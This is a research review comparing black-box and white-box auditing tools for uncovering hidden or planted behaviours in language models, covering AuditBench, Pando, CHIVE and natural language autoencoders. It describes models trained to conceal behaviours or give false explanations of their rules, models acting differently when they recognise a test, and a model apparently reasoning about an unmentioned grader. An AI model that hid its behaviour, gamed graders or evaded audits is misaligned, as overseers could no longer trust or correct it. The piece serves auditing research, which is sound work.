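The models needed a correction after the first release. About 11% of the training examples for the stronger training against confession ended with a user message where the model's reply should have been, so some models continued past the end of their replies and made up the user's answer. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed this, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The success rate for chat alone is now 35.5%, compared with about 37% in their March 2026 summary. Later, in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested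 their own method on seven of the benchmark's smaller models, which are based on Alibaba's Qwen. They chose models that clearly showed their hidden behaviour, using criteria registered in advance. The benchmark's main results come from the Llama models, but this kind of check is sensible because researchers might otherwise blame a tool for missing a behaviour that the model hardly shows.

Sheshadri and colleagues also note that their main results rest on a single base model, which may have had odd habits before they planted anything. They think more work on the tools would probably raise the scores. Behaviours planted by narrow training may leave clearer traces inside a model than those that develop naturally, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether uplift measured on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

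AuditBench is also not quite a common task evaluation. The same researchers planted the behaviours, built the tools and scored the results, and nobody committed to sparse autoencoders entered a system of their own. The losing side therefore has little reason to accept the result as final. But the models and code are public, so any group that thinks the researchers used its method badly can try to do better.

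### Models that explain themselves

Black-box methods may also be ahead because it is often easy to get a model to talk about its planted behaviour. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed et al., 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder. If careful questions would reveal a behaviour anyway, a white-box tool that seems to reveal it may have added nothing.

They tested this by controlling how well models explained themselves. Each of 720 small models learned a yes-or-no rule based on one to four of ten facts. A model might decide whether to buy a car by its horsepower and age. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third had no training in explanation, and a third learned to give a false rule based on other facts, such as colour. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with a white-box reading of the same ten, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

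Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a white-box reading can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2).

Here I is the information the reading gives about the model's next decision beyond what the agent could learn from the question, the earlier decisions and the model's explanation. If the explanation reveals the rule, I and the gain are both zero. If I is 0.005 nats, even a perfect investigator gains at most five percentage points.

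Black-box questions did at least as well as every white-box tool when the models explained themselves truthfully. When the models gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based tools, which estimate how much each fact affects the decision, raised accuracy by three to five points. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and a circuit-tracing method gave no reliable benefit even then. Zhong and colleagues think this is because the outputs of these three methods mostly reflected which facts were in the question and their values, rather than which facts decided the answer.

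The result supports the critics' claim that many reported gains from white-box methods could come from behaviour that questions would have revealed, but it also shows that the tools can help when a model won't explain itself. The gain was small, though, even with rules far simpler than any real hidden aim and researchers who knew what information to look for. In an auditing game with planted biases, *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that black-box audits succeeded more often on models that mentioned their bias more often in their written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. Black-box tools may therefore lose some of their advantage on models that reason less openly.

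A newer method tries to get models to describe their own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with known behaviours from the same base model, then trained one small add-on, the adapter, that makes any of these models do so when asked. On AuditBench, the investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best of the earlier white-box tools. These figures probably come from the uncorrected models, so they aren't comparable with the 58.0% above.

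The adapter counts here as a white-box method because investigators need a model's weights to attach it. It overtook black-box tools within about two months of the benchmark's release. Yet it doesn't explain how the model works, so Amodei and other supporters of mechanistic interpretability could hardly cite its success as evidence for their agenda. It is also better at reporting what later training added than what was already in the base model. For two AuditBench behaviours, a simpler version of the adapter gave correct descriptions 22% and 26% of the time when the researchers added the behaviour after training the adapter. The rates were 8% and 10% when the behaviour was already in the model from which they built the adapter.

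## Do results on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones?

Planted behaviours give researchers an answer key, but developers mainly need to find behaviours that arose in ordinary training. Retrieval researchers had similar doubts about their answer keys and tested them by changing the assessors and the pools. Several groups have now run comparable experiments on model organisms. Some changed how they planted the behaviour, and one replaced planted behaviours with natural ones.

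### Traces of narrow training

Researchers make most model organisms by narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples that all concern one thing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this leaves marks that simple tools can read. They ran each model on 10,000 ordinary web texts, both before and after the narrow training, and calculated

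δ = average of (activations after − activations before)

for each of the first five tokens. They then converted δ into words, and also added it to the model's activations to steer its writing. One model had learned to love cats from training on nothing but lists of numbers. Its δ converted into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

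An AI agent with these readings identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 models, after asking each model and its original at most five questions. An agent without the readings could ask 50 questions but identified the subject for only 39%.

Minder and colleagues treat this apparent big win for white-box methods as a warning about the models. If every training example shares a theme, a model can reduce its errors by representing that theme all the time, even when the text is about something else. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind. The traces also faded when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data. With equal amounts of unrelated and original text, no agent's average grade reached the level for naming the general subject. An agent that does well on narrowly trained models may therefore be relying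 on a clue that natural behaviours don't provide.

### One habit, seven ways to train it

AuditBench had already found that the tools' success varied with the training method, but its models differed in how often they showed their behaviours. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues controlled for this difference in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). They trained 61 small models (about a billion parameters each) to have one of three harmless habits: stating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions.

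They used three kinds of training data: example conversations, invented documents, and preference pairs, in which the model learns to prefer an answer that shows the habit over one that doesn't. They used each kind with and without unrelated data, which gave six methods. For the seventh, they put the preference pairs into the base model's original training, to imitate how a habit might arise by accident. They adjusted the training until models given the same habit by different methods showed it about equally often.

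The table gives the results for five models with the submarine habit. The last column is the average probability of telltale words when the researchers applied the logit lens to the difference between each model's activations and the original model's.

| Training method | Mentions submarines when the subject is military | Probability on telltale words |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs within the original training | 81% | 3% |
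| Preference pairs afterwards, with unrelated data | 78% | 10% |
| Preference pairs afterwards, alone | 75% | 21% |
| Conversations, with unrelated data | 77% | 16% |
| Conversations alone | 75% | 69% |

The models behave almost identically, yet the same tool measures the habit as about twenty times stronger in the last one than in the first. The results also depend on the choice of layer. These figures come from the final layer, but one layer earlier, the model in the last row had the lowest figure of the five, about 0.3%.

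The researchers also made 96 models by distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" that already has the habit. The students showed the habits about as often as their teachers. But activation oracles led to the right habit only 16.3% of the time for students of trained teachers, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. When the teacher had learned from preference pairs, the figure was 5.6%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that this is because a student learns the habit from the teacher's ordinary answers rather than from the original training data, which has an unnatural style.

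Mixing in unrelated data was a less dependable remedy than Minder's results suggested. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the habit clearly harder to find in two and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four.

This could make any ranking of tools unreliable, because the training methods that hid a habit best varied with the tool, habit and base model. Suppose tool A finds 60% of habits in models trained on conversations and 10% in distilled ones, while tool B finds 40% and 30%. With equal numbers of each kind of model, the tools tie at 35%. A ranks higher if most of the test models were trained on conversations and B if most were distilled, and nobody knows which mixture most resembles natural behaviours.

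These models were very small and had trivial habits, and larger models might give steadier results. The main scores also depended on comparing each model with a version that lacked the habit. The tools generally did worse without that comparison, and a developer looking for a natural fault may have no fault-free version to use. The study also does not rank white-box tools against black-box ones, because its main results exclude models whose habit was too easy to guess from ordinary output.

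### Training that damages the model

*How to train your model organism* gives evidence that careless training can make a planted behaviour harder for white-box tools to read, as well as easier. If so, readers cannot correct for planting simply by marking the scores down. The paper's authors retrained 80 of the small rule-following models from *Pando*. The original models had lost some of their ability to chat, and one gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision, which would put a black-box investigator at a disadvantage.

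After the models were retrained with preference pairs, the logit lens improved most on those whose general knowledge and chat had recovered most. In 19 models from Szablewski's collection, the logit lens's success also correlated at 0.76 with the model's general knowledge score. Correlations like these can't prove that the damage hid the behaviour, but they make it risky to conclude that a tool doesn't work because it failed on a damaged model.

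One remedy is to move the model partway back towards the original by averaging their weights:

W = (1 − q) × W(original) + q × W(trained).

Setting q to 1 keeps the full planted behaviour, and setting it to 0 restores the original model. A value in between can keep most of the behaviour while repairing some of the damage.

### Natural behaviours with testable causes

Better training makes a planted behaviour more realistic, but somebody still has to plant it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Adam Karvonen and colleagues instead looked for odd behaviours that models already had. Their automated procedure, CHIVE, has four steps:

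1. It runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. An AI investigator reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in various ways, collects 30 new responses each time, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate AI judge checks whether these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

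For example, an investigator asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than the first value, then adds the second. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave 2 to 9. This kind of mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, it appeared in 1 of 30. Gemma's answers had evidently depended on the names "max" and "min" rather than on the arithmetic. With "upper" and "lower", about 57% of the answers were wrong.

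The measured changes provide an answer key that doesn't depend on the investigator's opinion. An investigation for the test set cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model, so an organiser could afford new questions for every round.

Karvonen and colleagues used this key to test three tools that read activations. An AI agent saw a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability of the claim that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. When the claim was true, the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points. When it was false, the edit had changed the frequency by at most 15 points, although the investigator had thought it promising enough to try.

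The agent worked either from the transcript alone or with up to five uses of one tool. The three tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a natural language autoencoder, in which one model describes an activation in English and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The table shows the ROC-AUC for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
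|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini perform considerably worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, but this didn't help.

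### Why the tools didn't help

The agents did pay attention to the tools. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to say that the edit wouldn't matter. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on the false ones, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

In one earlier trial, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma chose "xqc", the name of a famous streamer, which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool listed in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, the agent had noticed that "xqc" appeared nowhere else and got the answer right.

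The descriptions usually included both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but they included the causal link between the two for only 3 of 479 true claims.

This suggests why success with planted behaviours may not carry over. If a model with a secret word has activations that point strongly to "ship" while it answers a question about the weather, an investigator can flag "ship" because it appears nowhere in the conversation. Natural language autoencoders do well at this. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), their descriptions stated the secret word at 14–27% of positions in the text, for twelve models trained to hide one. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) also recovered the word from most of their models by describing how the activations had changed. But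 the cause of Gemma's arithmetic mistake was already in the prompt, so an investigator learns nothing new from a tool that reports "max" and "min".

However, CHIVE changed the question as well as the kind of behaviour. In an auditing game the investigator asks what a model is hiding, while CHIVE's agent had to predict whether a particular edit would matter. The tools might fail at that with planted behaviours too, as sparse autoencoders and the logit lens did in *Pando*. To find out whether the question or the kind of behaviour explains the failure, somebody would have to ask CHIVE's kind of question about both planted and natural behaviours in the same models.

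A follow-up study, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), supports the idea that the type of question matters. It tested whether descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations contain things the model picks up but can't report well, such as a writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text. Nobody had planted this knowledge, so the tools can reveal at least some things a model learned naturally.

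They also gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they tested whether the autoencoder could show if the mark had caused the error. A better autoencoder, which read more layers and made fewer false statements, scored higher on most of their tests but not on this one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

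### What CHIVE left untested

All three tools read activations. Methods that trace a computation through a model's weights might show the missing link between cause and behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues did not test any. They also barred the agents from steering the model or otherwise changing its activations, because that would come close to running the experiment the agents were supposed to predict.

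That rule was necessary, but it excluded the way interpretability researchers have usually checked their explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers thought the model first worked out "Texas" and then "Austin". When they replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The replacement probably wouldn't have produced that answer if the explanation had been wrong.

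A natural language autoencoder gets no such check in training, where its descriptions score well if the second model can rebuild the activation from them. Šekrst and Geld object that this only shows a description identifies the activation, much as a number plate identifies a car but contains no information about how it runs. CHIVE's negative result is therefore strong evidence about reading activations with current tools, but weak evidence about interpretability as a whole.

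The best possible score is also unknown. If some of these edits are impossible to predict without trying them, an ROC-AUC of 0.82 might be close to the limit and leave little room for tools to improve it. Karvonen and colleagues partly addressed this with a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B, and found that no tool helped even on the claims where the agent had been unsure.

### A test made of questions that don't need the tool

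Anyone who can run CHIVE's experiments can find out directly whether an edit matters, so a tool that predicts the result has little practical use. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and argue that it is largely unavoidable. Their argument has five steps:

1. Interpretability tools are most valuable for questions that nobody can check in another way, such as whether a model behaved well because it had silently recognised a test.
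2. To score a tool, an organiser needs questions with known answers.
3. For questions about why a model did something, the known answers come from changing the prompt and running the model again. Anyone who can do that doesn't need the tool.
4. A scored test must therefore be a proxy, made of questions similar to the ones that matter.
5. A good score on the proxy is a reason to trust the tool more on the questions nobody can check, and a bad score is a reason to trust it less.

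Speech recognition didn't have this problem, because a typist can transcribe the same calls that customers want transcribed by machine. An organiser can therefore score machines on a random sample of those calls. There may be no comparable way to identify a model's unspoken reasons.

The third step is a little too strong, because answers sometimes emerge later by other means. Šekrst and Geld recount a case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to treat an English-speaking user as Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions led the researchers to look at the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the responses. The faulty data supported the explanation without any edit to the prompt. Such cases are rare, but a developer could save them and use them to test new tools.

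The fifth step depends on how similar the two kinds of question are. This is a matter of construct validity, which a score on the proxy can't settle. The researchers kept only behaviours with a fairly definite cause that a single edit could isolate, whereas a model's suspicion that it is being tested might come from dozens of small clues, none of which matters much alone. But many of CHIVE's questions depend on how a model interprets its input, and so does the question of whether it has recognised a test. If a tool can't link the name "max" to an arithmetic mistake, there isn't much reason to trust it on the harder question, though it might still do better there.

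### Suggesting causes and choosing between them

Supporters of interpretability can reply that CHIVE tested the wrong skill. Its agents had to judge a possible cause they were given, while many researchers use interpretability tools to come up with possible causes, which they then check by other means.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. Sparse autoencoders have succeeded at tasks in which the researcher doesn't know what to look for, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline. Their best-known failures came when the researcher named a concept beforehand, as in detecting whether a name belongs to a basketball player. If this is right, a contest in detecting known concepts will underrate sparse autoencoders.

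Karvonen and colleagues answer that possible causes are easy to think of. They took four cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly, including the replies in Russian. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models that had finished training before the cases were published, and asked for five guesses. Each model tried each case ten times. The right cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts for every model-case pair, and in all ten for six of the eight pairs. The researchers expect that a leading model could usually guess roughly the right cause of an odd behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts, so the harder job is to tell which guess is right.

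Four cases is a small sample, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have influenced what they included. Checking guesses also costs money, so a tool that moved the right cause from fortieth place to second would save 38 experiments, even if a model could have listed that cause without help.

The answer also applies only once somebody has noticed the odd behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing report that Anthropic researchers, while training Claude Opus 4.8, used natural language autoencoders to find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its reply mentioned. Karvonen and colleagues would say that auditors already suspect this kind of behaviour, but they accept that scanning many transcripts for strange readings is a real use of the autoencoders and that their test doesn't cover it.

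An organiser could test both skills with CHIVE's data. Investigators would see only the odd behaviour and edit the prompt until a change stopped it. The score would be the number of edits they needed, with and without a tool. A tool would lower that number if it suggested good causes or helped investigators reject bad ones.
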